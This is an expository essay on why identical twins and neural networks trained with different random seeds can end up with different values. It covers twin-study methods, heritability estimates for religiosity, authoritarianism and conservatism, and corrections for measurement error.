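# Differences in Values Between Identical Twins and Between Neural Networks That Differ Only in Random Seed

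## What twin correlations, reward functions and random seeds are

Identical twins develop from a single fertilized egg and have nearly the same DNA, but they can still have different convictions. One twin may be devout and the other an atheist, or the two may vote for opposing parties. Artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind modern AI, learn by adjusting large numbers of internal settings called weights. Similarly, two networks whose training differs only in its chance elements can do equally well on the training task but follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs.

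A reward function is the rule that turns events into the reward signal from which a brain or an AI system learns. Identical twins presumably inherit nearly the same reward function, and programmers can give two AI agents exactly the same one. If the learners still come to value different things, this could mean that a reward function does not determine what a learner values, but that conclusion depends largely on what the measurements mean. A twin correlation is easy to misread, and so is heritability, the figure researchers most often derive from it.

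### The twin method

A twin correlation measures how closely twins' scores match across many pairs. It runs from 0, when twins are no more alike than strangers, to 1, when both twins always have the same score. For attitudes, identical twins' correlations mostly lie between about 0.3 and 0.6. These correlations alone cannot separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, because most identical twins share both. Researchers therefore also study fraternal twins, who come from two eggs and, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants on which people differ.

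The simplest model divides the variance of a trait (the spread of scores in a population) into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share from additive genetic effects, meaning effects of individual genes that sum. C is the share from the shared environment, the non-genetic influences that make people raised together more alike. E is the share from the nonshared environment. Despite its name, E covers whatever makes identical twins raised together differ, including chance and measurement error. Chen, Moraczewski and Taylor (2025), who set out the model in full in *Improving accuracy and precision of heritability estimation in twin studies*, argue that measurement error should have its own term, because leaving it in E can make heritability look too low.

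Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common. Fraternal twins have all of C in common but only half of A. Hence:

- identical-twin correlation = A + C
- fraternal-twin correlation = A/2 + C
- E = 1 − identical-twin correlation

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so A is twice the difference between the two correlations. C is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one.

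Suppose researchers give thousands of twin pairs a questionnaire on attitudes to authority and find a correlation of 0.60 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. Then A = 2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.40, C = 2 × 0.40 − 0.60 = 0.20, and E = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Identical twins can still differ substantially when their correlation is 0.60. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, identical twins differ by about 7 points on average, compared with about 11 for two strangers.

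These estimates depend on several assumptions, which *How to estimate heritability* (Barry, Walker and colleagues, 2022) lists. The most contested is that shared surroundings matter equally for both kinds of twins. If people treat identical twins more alike because they are identical, and the treatment shapes the trait, the model counts its effect as A. Some researchers have tested this assumption on twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical. The online essay *Heritability* quotes the psychologist Eric Turkheimer as saying that such tests generally suggest the assumption is reasonable, though he advises against obsessing over the second decimal. Genetic similarity between parents causes an error in the other direction, because their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants and the model counts the excess as C.

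A trait may also depend on particular combinations of genes. Fraternal twins have roughly a one in two chance of sharing any one variant, which leaves about a one in four chance of sharing a given combination of two. Identical twins share every combination, so on such a trait they are more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. The formula for C can then give a negative number, a sign that the simple model does not fit.

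### Why the correlation of twins reared apart needs no squaring

Identical twins who grew up in separate homes give a more direct estimate of the genetic share of the variance. *The Problem of Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Estimation of Heritability*, a 1976 paper by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, works out the algebra. One twin's score, measured from the population average, is g + u, where g is the genetic part and u is everything else. The other twin's score is g + u′, with the same g. If u and u′ are uncorrelated with each other and with g, the two scores share only g, so their covariance equals the variance of g. The twin correlation is this covariance divided by the total variance, so it equals the genetic share. In the invented example, separated twins would correlate at 0.40.

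The twin correlation of 0.40 is already the genetic share of the variance, so it doesn't need to be squared to 0.16. Each twin's score correlates with the unseen g at about 0.63, and the correlation between the twins is the product of those two correlations, 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40. Squaring 0.40 would give the share of variance in one twin's score that can be predicted from the other's.

The estimate includes effects that genes have only in combination, because identical twins share those too. Geneticists call this broad heritability, whereas narrow heritability counts only additive effects.

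Real separated twins rarely meet the conditions. Jensen himself pointed out that they shared a womb and often grew up in the same social class, or even in different branches of one family. Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), in *Missing compared to what?*, criticize researchers' use of such data on the same grounds. If the separate homes in the invented example were half as alike as a single home, the correlation would be 0.50 and would overstate the genetic share. Lalumière, in *Behavioural Genetics*, adds that agencies screen adoptive families, which narrows the range of homes. With half the usual variance in home influences, the correlation in the example would be 0.44.

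Lalumière reproduces a set of IQ correlations that shows how much the methods' estimates can differ. Identical twins correlated at 0.86 when raised together and 0.72 when raised apart, and fraternal twins raised together correlated at 0.60. The identical twins raised apart give a genetic share of 0.72, but comparing the two kinds of twins raised together gives only 0.52. Gene combinations cannot explain the gap, because if genes accounted for 0.72 and the shared home for the other 0.14, fraternal twins should correlate at no more than 0.50, not 0.60. Similar adoptive homes or parents who resemble each other in IQ could explain it.

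For this reason, some critics reject the direct reading. In *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, Joseph (2022) faults that study, the best known of its kind, for basing its IQ estimate on identical twins alone and omitting the separated fraternal twins who served as controls. In nearly complete data that appeared later, the two groups' correlations did not differ significantly. Separated twins are rare, so a study could easily miss a real difference, but Joseph has a point that the identical-twin figure is more reliable when compared with a control group.

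### What heritability does not mean

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It is a poor guide to whether genes cause the trait. Genes cause people to grow arms, but the heritability of arm number is low, because almost everyone has two and the few people who have fewer mostly lost an arm in an accident. *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (Block, 1996) gives an example of high heritability without a direct genetic cause. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it was associated with a chromosomal difference, even though no gene directly causes people to wear earrings.

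The same reasoning applies to inborn rewards. Suppose every human is born with the same circuit that makes company pleasant and isolation painful. This circuit could shape everyone's values without adding to their heritability, because everyone has it. Twin studies detect only inherited differences, so low heritability for a value would be poor evidence that inborn rewards don't influence it.

Heritability also describes a population, not a single person, and changes with the population. Block quotes the political scientist Charles Murray, who mistakenly explained a heritability of 60 percent as "60 percent of the IQ in any given person". Block imagines a million clones of one politician, raised in very different surroundings. Their IQs would vary, but the heritability would be zero because the clones would not differ genetically. Networks trained by one recipe resemble those clones, because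 the recipe they share cannot be the source of differences among them.

Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this dependence in *Worldwide Well-Being*. Earlier studies within single countries suggested that life satisfaction has a heritability of about 0.38 and that shared environment has no effect on it, which corresponds to correlations of 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins. Røysamb and colleagues simulated twins with those correlations in 157 countries, using each country's real average and spread of life satisfaction, and pooled the results. The correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.34. Heritability fell to about 0.32, and the effect of shared environment rose from zero to about 0.18. Twins in Finland share the advantage of living there, but a study of Finns alone can't detect it because everyone in the sample has it.

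Heritability also does not show whether a trait can change. Lalumière notes that average IQ scores rose for decades while IQ remained highly heritable. Feldman and Ramachandran argue that heritabilities of 5 percent and 95 percent are equally uninformative about whether an intervention would work.

### Reward functions, reward signals and values

The word "reward" can mean a rule for giving points, the points themselves, or, loosely, a learner's goals. Imagine a warehouse robot that learns in simulation. Its reward function is a line of code that gives one point when a parcel lands on the delivery pad and nothing otherwise. The reward signal is the stream of points the robot receives as it acts, which the training program uses to strengthen whatever behavior led up to a point. The robot's values are what it ends up pursuing.

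Suppose that every simulated warehouse had a lamp above the pad. A robot that heads for the pad and a robot that heads for the lamp would earn the same points. They would behave differently only in a building where the lamp hangs somewhere else, and by then the reward function may no longer be running, since engineers often stop training a system before they deploy it. How far a system's values differ from its reward function in this way is disputed.

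The human case has an extra complication, because the same inborn machinery can lead identical twins to different values. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a scientist who feels ashamed after making an embarrassing mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The pang of shame is a negative reward signal. The inborn machinery that produces it is the reward function, which can hardly contain the concept "important scientist", since a person has to learn that. The scientist's standing wish for his colleague's respect is a value. An identical twin who had become a violinist might feel the same pang over a wrong note in front of a conductor. The twins would then want different people's respect, because the reward function they share takes experience as its input.

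The *Asterisk* essay uses this example to introduce a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with little useful content and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A circuit that learns to predict shame from the thought "he saw my mistake", for example, links an inborn reaction to a learned concept.

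The essay is sympathetic to this hypothesis but calls it "far from validated in its details". Some findings fit it. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory would place a complicated set of inborn rules. Young songbirds have dopamine neurons that respond to how closely a note matches the song they memorized from a tutor, so the standard the brain uses to issue reward is partly learned. Neither finding shows that the brain divides as cleanly as Byrnes suggests, or that Thought Assessors exist.

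### What a random seed sets

On this view, the learning part of the brain starts as a somewhat random scaffold, and artificial networks start from random weights. A computer gets this randomness from a formula that turns a starting number, called the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Each seed gives its own fixed sequence, which the training program uses at several points.

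The training program first uses the random sequence to set the starting weights. These must differ, because units that started with identical weights would receive identical corrections and never learn different functions. The program also shuffles the examples and presents them in small batches, adjusting the weights after each batch, so two runs can see the same examples but receive the corrections in a different order. Many programs also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The seed determines which units are switched off at each step. Researchers can give each of these elements its own seed and vary one while holding the others fixed. But repeating a seed does not always reproduce a network exactly, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

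The seed also controls exploration in agents, which are systems that learn by acting. An agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, and it usually picks some of them at random. One run may happen to find a shortcut in the first hour that another run never finds. The two agents then visit different places and collect different rewards under the same reward function. A new seed therefore changes the experience an agent learns from, whereas a network that trains on a fixed set of examples gets the same examples whatever its seed.

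## How alike identical twins are in attitudes and values

Most of the evidence on the values of separated twins comes from one project, the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. The psychologist Thomas Bouchard started it at the University of Minnesota in 1979, and he and his colleagues tested new pairs until 2000. Each pair spent a week taking psychological and medical tests. According to Joseph, the final sample had 81 identical and 56 fraternal pairs. About 45 percent came from the United States and 32 percent from England, and most volunteered after seeing a media appeal or news coverage of the study.

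The team's best-known paper appeared in *Science* in 1990, when the sample included 56 identical pairs with an average age of 41. On average, these twins had spent five months together before they were separated, and they met again 30 years later. By the time they were tested, though, the average pair had spent a total of 112 weeks in contact, and individual pairs ranged from one week to almost 24 years.

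Bouchard's team compared the separated twins with identical twins who had grown up together. For attitudes, they reported these correlations:

| Measure | Identical twins raised apart | Identical twins raised together |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Nonreligious social attitudes | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Traditionalism | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Traditionalism is a personality-test scale that measures how much people favor strict morals and conventional behavior. The twins who grew up together were hardly more alike than those who grew up apart, and on nonreligious attitudes they were slightly less alike, presumably by chance. If the separated twins' homes were unrelated, genes account for about half of the variance in religiosity and traditionalism and about a third in other attitudes.

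However, a sample this small leaves a lot of room for error. If 50 pairs have a correlation of 0.50, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.68. A shared home could therefore add 0.1 or even 0.2 to the correlation without producing a clear difference in the Minnesota comparison.

### What a correlation of 0.5 looks like

A correlation of 0.5 may sound like close agreement, but twins with that correlation often disagree. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between twins depends on the correlation, r, and the standard deviation, SD:

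expected gap = 1.13 × SD × √(1 − r)

The variance of the difference between the two scores is 2 × SD² × (1 − r), and its square root is the standard deviation of the difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.80 times that standard deviation. The 1.13 in the formula is 0.80 × √2.

Two strangers, whose correlation is 0, therefore differ by 1.13 SD on average. Twins with a correlation of 0.5 differ by 0.80 SD, which is less than a third smaller. The average difference is 0.94 SD at a correlation of 0.3, which is close to the figures for nonreligious attitudes, and still 0.71 SD at 0.6.

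Suppose that everyone above the median on a conservatism scale votes for one party and everyone below it votes for the other. Strangers would vote alike half of the time. Twins would vote alike about 60 percent of the time if their scores had a correlation of 0.3, 67 percent at 0.5, and 70 percent at 0.6. Now suppose that one twin scores one SD above the average, which is more conservative than 84 percent of people. With a correlation of 0.5, the other twin's expected score would be half an SD above the average, but there would still be a 28 percent chance that the other twin was more liberal than the average person.

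### Religiousness, authoritarianism and conservatism

The Minnesota researchers also studied religious attitudes in more depth. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values* covers five measures of religious commitment in 84 pairs of twins raised apart and a much larger group raised together. Genes accounted for about half of the variance on all five measures.

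In *Authoritarianism revisited*, McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues (1999) studied right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, convention and harsh treatment of people who break the rules. They combined data from 77 twin pairs raised apart and 857 raised together, and attributed about 50 percent of the variance to genes and 35 percent to the nonshared environment. This implies a correlation of about 0.65 for identical twins raised together. Either shared homes or resemblance between the parents could explain the remaining 15 percent.

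*Evidence for the construct validity and heritability of the Wilson–Patterson conservatism scale* (McGue, Bouchard and colleagues, 2003) estimated the heritability of conservatism at 0.56, using 54 identical and 46 fraternal pairs of twins raised apart. The twins read a list of catch-phrases, such as "death penalty" and "school prayer", and circled "yes", "no" or a question mark beside each one. Conservatism was nearly unrelated to IQ, so similar intelligence cannot explain why the twins agreed.

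These results are less independent than they look, because the twins came from one pool and the questionnaires overlap. Bouchard, in *Authoritarianism, Religiousness, and Conservatism*, puts the correlations among the three attitudes at 0.50 to 0.70. He treats them as parts of a single trait and suggests that a disposition to obey authority causes it. If he is right, the Minnesota papers largely measured the same inherited difference several times. Such a disposition would also leave open much of what a person believes, since a devout Catholic and a loyal communist official might both be unusually deferential, but to different authorities.

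Studies of twins raised together are much larger. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) reviews several that used versions of the catch-phrase questionnaire. In a large Australian sample, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. An analysis that pooled several groups of twins attributed 40 percent of the variance to genes, 18 percent to the shared environment and 42 percent to the nonshared environment, which implies an identical-twin correlation of 0.58.

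*Comparing the biological and cultural inheritance of personality and social attitudes* (Eaves, Heath and colleagues, 1999) analyzed questionnaires from 29,691 Americans in a project known as the Virginia 30,000. About half were twins, and the others were their parents, spouses, siblings and adult children, so the researchers could compare 80 kinds of relationship instead of two. Genes contributed to both personality and attitudes, but the family environment affected attitudes much more than personality. Spouses also resembled each other considerably in attitudes but hardly at all in personality. The Virginia results therefore suggest a larger role for the home than the Minnesota table does. They deserve more weight on this point, because 50 or so separated pairs are too few to detect a moderate effect of the home.

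### Trust, altruism and social rank

Politics and religion are only part of what people value. In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) asked Norwegian twins how much they trusted other people and how often they had done things such as donating blood or giving money to a stranger in need. The twins also answered questions about authoritarianism and social dominance orientation, the preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. The twins were aged 56 to 71, and the sample included 708 complete pairs.

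| Trait | Genes | Shared environment | Nonshared environment | Implied identical-twin correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Trust | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Altruism | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last column is 1 minus the nonshared share. Identical twins were about twice as alike in authoritarianism as in trust or social dominance. Nearly half of the resemblance in authoritarianism came from the shared environment, although most of these twins must have left their childhood homes decades earlier. In trust and social dominance, two identical twins would fall on the same side of the median only about 60 percent of the time. The altruism figure is the least certain because answers to its five questions correlate only weakly. For example, people who give blood are not especially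 likely to help push a stranger's car out of the snow.

Some psychologists have argued that authoritarian or competitive outlooks grow out of insecure bonds with parents. Kleppesto and colleagues tested this by also measuring how anxious or distant the twins were in close relationships. These tendencies were almost unrelated to either outlook, with correlations no higher than 0.11. Authoritarianism and social dominance, however, shared most of their genetic influences, with a genetic correlation of 0.74.

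### Why age matters

The reasons for twins' resemblance seem to change as they grow up. Schwabe and colleagues summarize an earlier study in which Lindon Eaves and colleagues compared twins aged 9 to 75. Eaves's team found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before about age 20. Identical twins were clearly more alike than fraternal twins only after that age.

Religiousness follows a similar pattern. Discover Magazine's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes research in which 273 pairs of male twins, with an average age of 33, rated how religious they were now and how religious they had been when they were younger. From the earlier period to the present, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for identical twins and from 0.59 to 0.42 for fraternal twins. Because the fraternal correlation fell more, the estimated genetic share of the variation rose from 12 percent in adolescence to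 44 percent in adulthood, while the share from the shared environment fell from 56 percent to 18 percent. The men were relying on memory, however, and twins who remember the same churchgoing household may rate their younger selves too similarly.

One explanation is that parents decide whether a ten-year-old goes to church, whereas adults decide for themselves. Two adults with the same genes may be drawn to similar friends, partners and newspapers, which reinforce their leanings. Bouchard's team suggested in 1990 that genes influence most psychological traits in this indirect way. If so, much of the variation attributed to genes comes from experiences that people seek out.

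*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) tested this idea on German families, using data from TwinLife, a long-running study that draws its families at random from population registers. Members of 1,440 twin families answered, including 1,198 complete twin pairs, 435 other siblings and 2,016 parents. The twins were in three age groups, with average ages of 15, 21 and 27.

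Everyone responded to four items on authoritarianism, such as "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue," and four on social dominance, such as "If some groups kept to themselves, we would have fewer problems."

Including additional relatives lets researchers separate influences that the simple twin model combines. Fraternal twins and ordinary siblings are equally related and have the same parents, but only twins are the same age. If fraternal twins are more alike, the likely reason is some influence that only twins share. The parents' answers show how closely couples resemble each other and whether parents influence their children other than through genes. They also help to estimate passive gene–environment correlation, which arises when parents give their children both a genetic leaning and a home that encourages it. For example, authoritarian parents may have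 children who are genetically inclined toward obedience and then raise them strictly.

On both scales, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, and fraternal twins tended to be more alike than ordinary siblings. The total share of the variation due to genes was similar for the two scales, as was the share due to influences that only twins have in common. Environmental influences common to all siblings, beyond those from the parents, were negligible.

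Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism in ways that did not depend on genes, and passive gene–environment correlation accounted for 17 percent of the variance. Combinations of genes also affected authoritarianism, but none of these influences had a detectable effect on social dominance. After correction for measurement error, influences specific to one person explained 37 percent of the variance in social dominance and 14 percent in authoritarianism.

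Kandler and colleagues suggest that authoritarian values are largely about cohesion within a group, such as a family. Disagreements about obedience or religion cause trouble at home, so people may choose partners partly because they agree on these subjects, and then build family life around that agreement. Attitudes to the ranking of social groups matter more outside the home. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it directly.

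Before analyzing the data, the researchers predicted that the genetic share would grow with age and that passive gene–environment correlation would shrink, but neither changed significantly. The influence of the environment that only twins share did grow, but only for authoritarianism. It was negligible at 15 but substantial among the adults, and twins in the oldest group were the most alike.

This is surprising, because shared surroundings should matter less once twins leave home. The researchers propose that young adults become interested in politics around voting age, and that twins discuss it with each other and with mutual friends. They consider it less likely that genes affecting the pace of maturity make twins seem alike at a given age, because the other siblings were close to the twins in average age and showed no similar effect.

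The study is weaker evidence on age than on the difference between the two scales. The three age groups were different people, so a difference between them could reflect when they grew up. The samples may also have been too small to detect a rise in the genetic share, and four questions give only a rough measure. The results therefore do not rule out the earlier finding that genes have little influence on conservatism before 20. They do suggest that adult identical twins may also agree because they continue to influence each other.

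### Were the separated twins really separated?

Joseph mainly criticizes the Minnesota study's IQ results, but many of his objections also apply to attitudes. He reviewed the case histories of 75 identical pairs in three older studies of twins "reared apart". A third of the pairs had lived together until at least their first birthday, and three-quarters had contact while growing up. In more than half, at least one twin went to live with a relative.

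The Minnesota twins were separated younger on average, but the study published few details about individual pairs. Bouchard acknowledged that twins "are not literally separated at birth, randomly assigned to homes" and tested before they have met.

If contact made the twins more alike, pairs with more contact should have had more similar scores. Bouchard, McGue and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness* (1999) with 35 identical pairs who grew up apart. One scale measured religion as a conviction that guides a person's life, and the other measured it as a source of comfort or company. Contact had no significant effect on the difference between identical twins on either scale. But with 35 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Fraternal pairs with more contact were more similar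 on the second scale. The researchers attributed this to chance, though they also warned that contact might influence some traits.

They then considered whether the twins had grown up in similar homes. The twins rated how much their families had emphasized religion and morality, and the ratings of separated identical twins correlated at 0.32. But similar homes would make the twins alike only if this emphasis also influenced adult religiousness. Among participants raised by unrelated families, family emphasis and adult religiousness correlated at only 0.10. Similar homes would therefore produce a twin correlation of 0.32 × 0.10 × 0.10, or about 0.003, whereas the actual correlation on the first scale was 0.37.

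Among people who grew up with biological relatives, the correlation between the home's religious emphasis and adult religiousness was 0.53. Even if all of that reflected the home's influence, similar homes would produce a twin correlation of only 0.09. The calculation is persuasive for religious emphasis, as far as people remember it accurately, but it cannot rule out similarities the questionnaire did not cover, such as a common language, social class or type of school.

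The separated fraternal twins are a more general check, because similar homes or biased recruitment should make them alike too. The 1990 paper left out their correlations for religiosity and traditionalism, as it did for IQ. The later papers on attitudes included fraternal twins, but the results are not always clear.

On religion as a conviction, Bouchard and colleagues found correlations of 0.37 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, roughly as a genetic explanation would predict. But the plausible range for the identical twins ran from 0.04 to 0.63. On religion as comfort or company, the fraternal twins were more alike (0.38) than the identical twins (0.24). The researchers called their genetic findings for this second scale tentative, but the data may not support even a tentative conclusion.

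Separated twins are also the same age, and people born in the same decade tend to share some attitudes. Bouchard and colleagues adjusted the scores for age and sex, which removes at least part of this problem. Appearance is harder to adjust for, because identical twins look alike wherever they grow up, and strangers may treat them in similar ways as a result.

Studies of twins raised together avoid the doubts about adoption, and some also avoid the problem of volunteers, but they depend on the assumption that identical and fraternal twins experience equally similar surroundings. Kandler and colleagues caution that if adult twins influence each other's political attitudes, and identical twins stay in closer touch than fraternal twins, the standard calculation counts the resulting similarity as genetic. Separated twins had much less opportunity to influence each other, and the heritability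 of conservatism estimated from them, 0.56, lies between the Virginia estimates of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women. The two designs have mostly different weaknesses, so their agreement makes some genetic influence likely, but it does not establish an exact figure.

### How much parents matter

Adoption studies can detect parents' influence more directly, since adoptive parents do not pass on their genes to the child. Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021) reproduces the abstract of a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes the researchers measured, both parents influenced their children through genes and in other ways. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and parents' nongenetic influence was largest for general political orientation and egalitarianism.

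Bob Altemeyer, the psychologist who developed the authoritarianism scale, found a still stronger effect. In 75 pairs of adoptive parents and children, authoritarianism correlated at 0.55, higher than between biological parents and their children. Bouchard and colleagues replied that researchers should repeat this in an older sample, because the effects of the home tend to fade after children leave. The study of children over 30 partly meets that objection, since it also found a lasting parental influence.

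Yet McCourt and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about authoritarianism. They found that people's scores were related to descriptions of their childhood home in ordinary families but not among adoptees, as we would expect if authoritarian parents pass on their genes as well as creating a particular kind of home. Both sets of findings can be right, because McCourt and colleagues asked about the atmosphere and rules of the home, whereas the adoption studies compared parents' attitudes with their children's. Parents may influence their children's politics by what they believe and talk about, even if strictness itself has little effect.

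Resemblance between parents can also inflate twin studies' estimates of the home's influence. In an earlier German study of authoritarianism, the correlation between twins' parents was 0.45. If couples in Norway had been that similar for generations, and genes explained all of the 0.63 correlation between identical twins there, the standard formula would give a shared environment effect of about 0.18 when the true effect was zero. Kleppesto and colleagues estimated 0.30, with a plausible range from 0.15 to 0.44. Resemblance between parents could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of the home, but probably not all of it.

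These disputes are about why identical twins are alike, and they don't change how much the twins differ. Parents who influence both twins in the same direction make them more alike, so that influence cannot explain why the twins disagree. The critics mostly argue that similar homes, contact between twins and the way twins are recruited into studies have inflated estimates of the effect of genes. If they are right, identical genes do even less to produce identical attitudes than the correlations suggest.

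### A narrow range of cultures

Nearly all of these twins grew up in a broadly Western culture. The Minnesota pairs came mostly from the United States and England, and the larger studies surveyed Americans, Australians, Germans and Norwegians. Bouchard has noted that the typical estimates of genetic influence come from affluent Western societies. Even twins raised apart would usually have heard the same language and had similar political parties and churches to choose from.

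The questionnaires mostly measure how devout or conservative a person is, not which faith or party they belong to. Two devout twins would both score high even if one were Catholic and the other Hindu. Most twins in these samples probably encountered the same few religions, so twins who are equally devout are also likely to share many beliefs for reasons that have little to do with genes. A high correlation between twins from neighboring towns also can't predict how alike they would be if one had grown up in rural Norway and the other in Iran.

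## What makes identical twins differ: measurement error, experience and chance

When identical twins' attitudes correlate at 0.3 to 0.6, 40 to 70 percent of the variance falls into E, the nonshared environment. In the 2016 Slate Star Codex blog essay *Non-Shared Environment Doesn't Just Mean Schools And Peers*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls this category "more of a dumpster" because it combines measurement error, the twins' different experiences, and chance in the development of their bodies and brains.

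### Correcting for measurement error

Questionnaires measure attitudes imperfectly. People misread a question, answer in a bad mood, or hesitate between "agree" and "strongly agree" and pick one. The reliability of a scale is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. If the reliability is 0.80, even the scores of twins with identical attitudes would correlate at only about 0.80.

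Suppose each twin's score is t + e, where t is the true attitude and e is a random error. The two twins' errors are unrelated, so they add nothing to the covariance between the scores, but they do add to the variance. The observed correlation is therefore the correlation between the true attitudes multiplied by the share of the variance that is not error. That share is the reliability, so dividing by it reverses the effect:

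corrected twin correlation = observed twin correlation / reliability

The correction changes the Minnesota results from 1990. Nonreligious attitudes were measured with single questions, which are unreliable. If their reliability is 0.48, the correlation of 0.34 between separated identical twins becomes 0.34 / 0.48 = 0.71. For religiosity, with a reliability of 0.80, the correlation rises only from 0.49 to 0.61. The twins had seemed less alike in their nonreligious attitudes than in their religiosity, but after correction they seem more alike.

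Assuming too low a reliability makes the corrected correlation too high. If the traditionalism scale were only as reliable as a single question, at 0.49, its corrected correlation would be 0.53 / 0.49 = 1.08, which is impossible. A result above 1 means that the twin correlation is too high by chance or that the reliability is too low, and 0.49 is much too low for this scale. The scale is part of a long personality questionnaire that Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues gave to 402 pairs of twins in *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (1988). When people retook the questionnaire after 30 days, the correlations between their two scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across its scales, with a median of 0.89. Those reliabilities put the corrected correlation for traditionalism between 0.58 and 0.65.

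*A Comparison Between 12 Scales in Tellegen's Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire*, from IPIP, an open collection of personality questions, supports the higher reliability. It reports an internal consistency of 0.87 for the traditionalism scale in a sample of 448 people. Internal consistency measures how well answers to a scale's questions agree on a single occasion.

The table splits the variance into error (1 minus the reliability) and real differences between the twins (the reliability minus the observed correlation). For traditionalism it uses the median reliability.

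| Measure | Observed correlation | Reliability | Error | Real difference | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonreligious attitudes, single questions | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Religiosity | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Traditionalism | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Error accounts for most of the apparent disagreement on single questions, but less than half on the two longer measures. Because these twins grew up apart, the real differences also include any effects of their different homes.

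Correction doesn't make a small study more precise. With 50 pairs, the plausible range for religiosity after correction is 0.31 to 0.85, which is wider than before.

Retest differences are also not always errors. Someone who supports the death penalty in March and opposes it in April may have read about a wrongful execution. When reliability is estimated from the retest correlation, this change of mind counts as error, and the correction removes it from the difference between the twins, although it is a real difference while it lasts. The problem grows with the time between the tests. But after a short interval, people may remember and repeat their earlier answers, which makes the scale look too reliable and the correction too small.

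### Asking people who know the twins

Researchers can reduce error further by asking other people to describe the twins. In *The Structure and Sources of Right-wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2016), Christian Kandler's group combined German twins' own answers with reports by people who knew them, and estimated what the two kinds of report had in common. This removes random error and the peculiarities of each rater.

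In their later study, Kandler and colleagues give the corrected correlations:

| Attitude | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Identical twins would fall on the same side of the median about 84 percent of the time for authoritarianism, with a correlation of 0.88, and about 73 percent of the time for social dominance, with a correlation of 0.66. Nonshared influences account for 12 percent of the variance in authoritarianism and 34 percent in social dominance, close to the 14 and 37 percent that the later study found in other German families after correcting for error in a different way. Individual experience or chance therefore seems to affect social dominance more than authoritarianism, and the difference does not seem to come only from how well the questionnaires measure the two attitudes.

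The 2016 analysis also examined the variation in social dominance that is not shared with authoritarianism. Genes had no significant effect on this variation, which came mostly from influences unique to each person.

Better measurement has a similar effect in personality research. According to Slate Star Codex, studies that rely on self-reports typically attribute about 40 percent of the variance in personality to genes. When Rainer Riemann and Kandler combined self-reports, other people's reports and several tests, the genetic share rose to about 85 percent.

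But such corrections may also remove real differences between twins. Suppose a woman defends her church's teachings in public but privately doubts them. Her friends will describe her as a firm believer, so a method that keeps only what she and her friends agree on may discard her doubt and miss how she differs from a twin who has none. The 0.88 is therefore best read as the similarity of attitudes that other people can see.

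### How much error is there in conservatism?

How similar identical twins appear in conservatism depends heavily on the assumed reliability of the questionnaire. The catch-phrase questionnaire's creators reported a reliability of 0.94, but Schwabe and colleagues calculated only 0.73 for the 28-item version used in Virginia. Correcting for measurement error would raise the pooled identical-twin correlation from 0.58 to 0.62 with the first figure and to 0.79 with the second.

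Reliability was lower because, as Schwabe and colleagues found, many of the catch-phrases mainly separated people who circled the question mark from people who gave a definite answer. "Capitalism" and "busing" were among the phrases that worked badly. If one twin circles "yes" and the other circles the question mark, they may disagree, or one of them may not know what the phrase means. The researchers kept nine phrases that distinguished liberals from conservatives more clearly, including "abortion", "divorce" and "gay rights".

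They then analyzed the answers of 2,795 identical and 3,280 fraternal pairs, first by adding up each person's answers and then with a measurement model, which estimates how strongly each phrase reflects conservatism and allows for error in the answers. The nonshared part of the variance was 35 percent (0.53 out of 1.52) with the totals and 9 percent (0.07 out of 0.79) with the measurement model.

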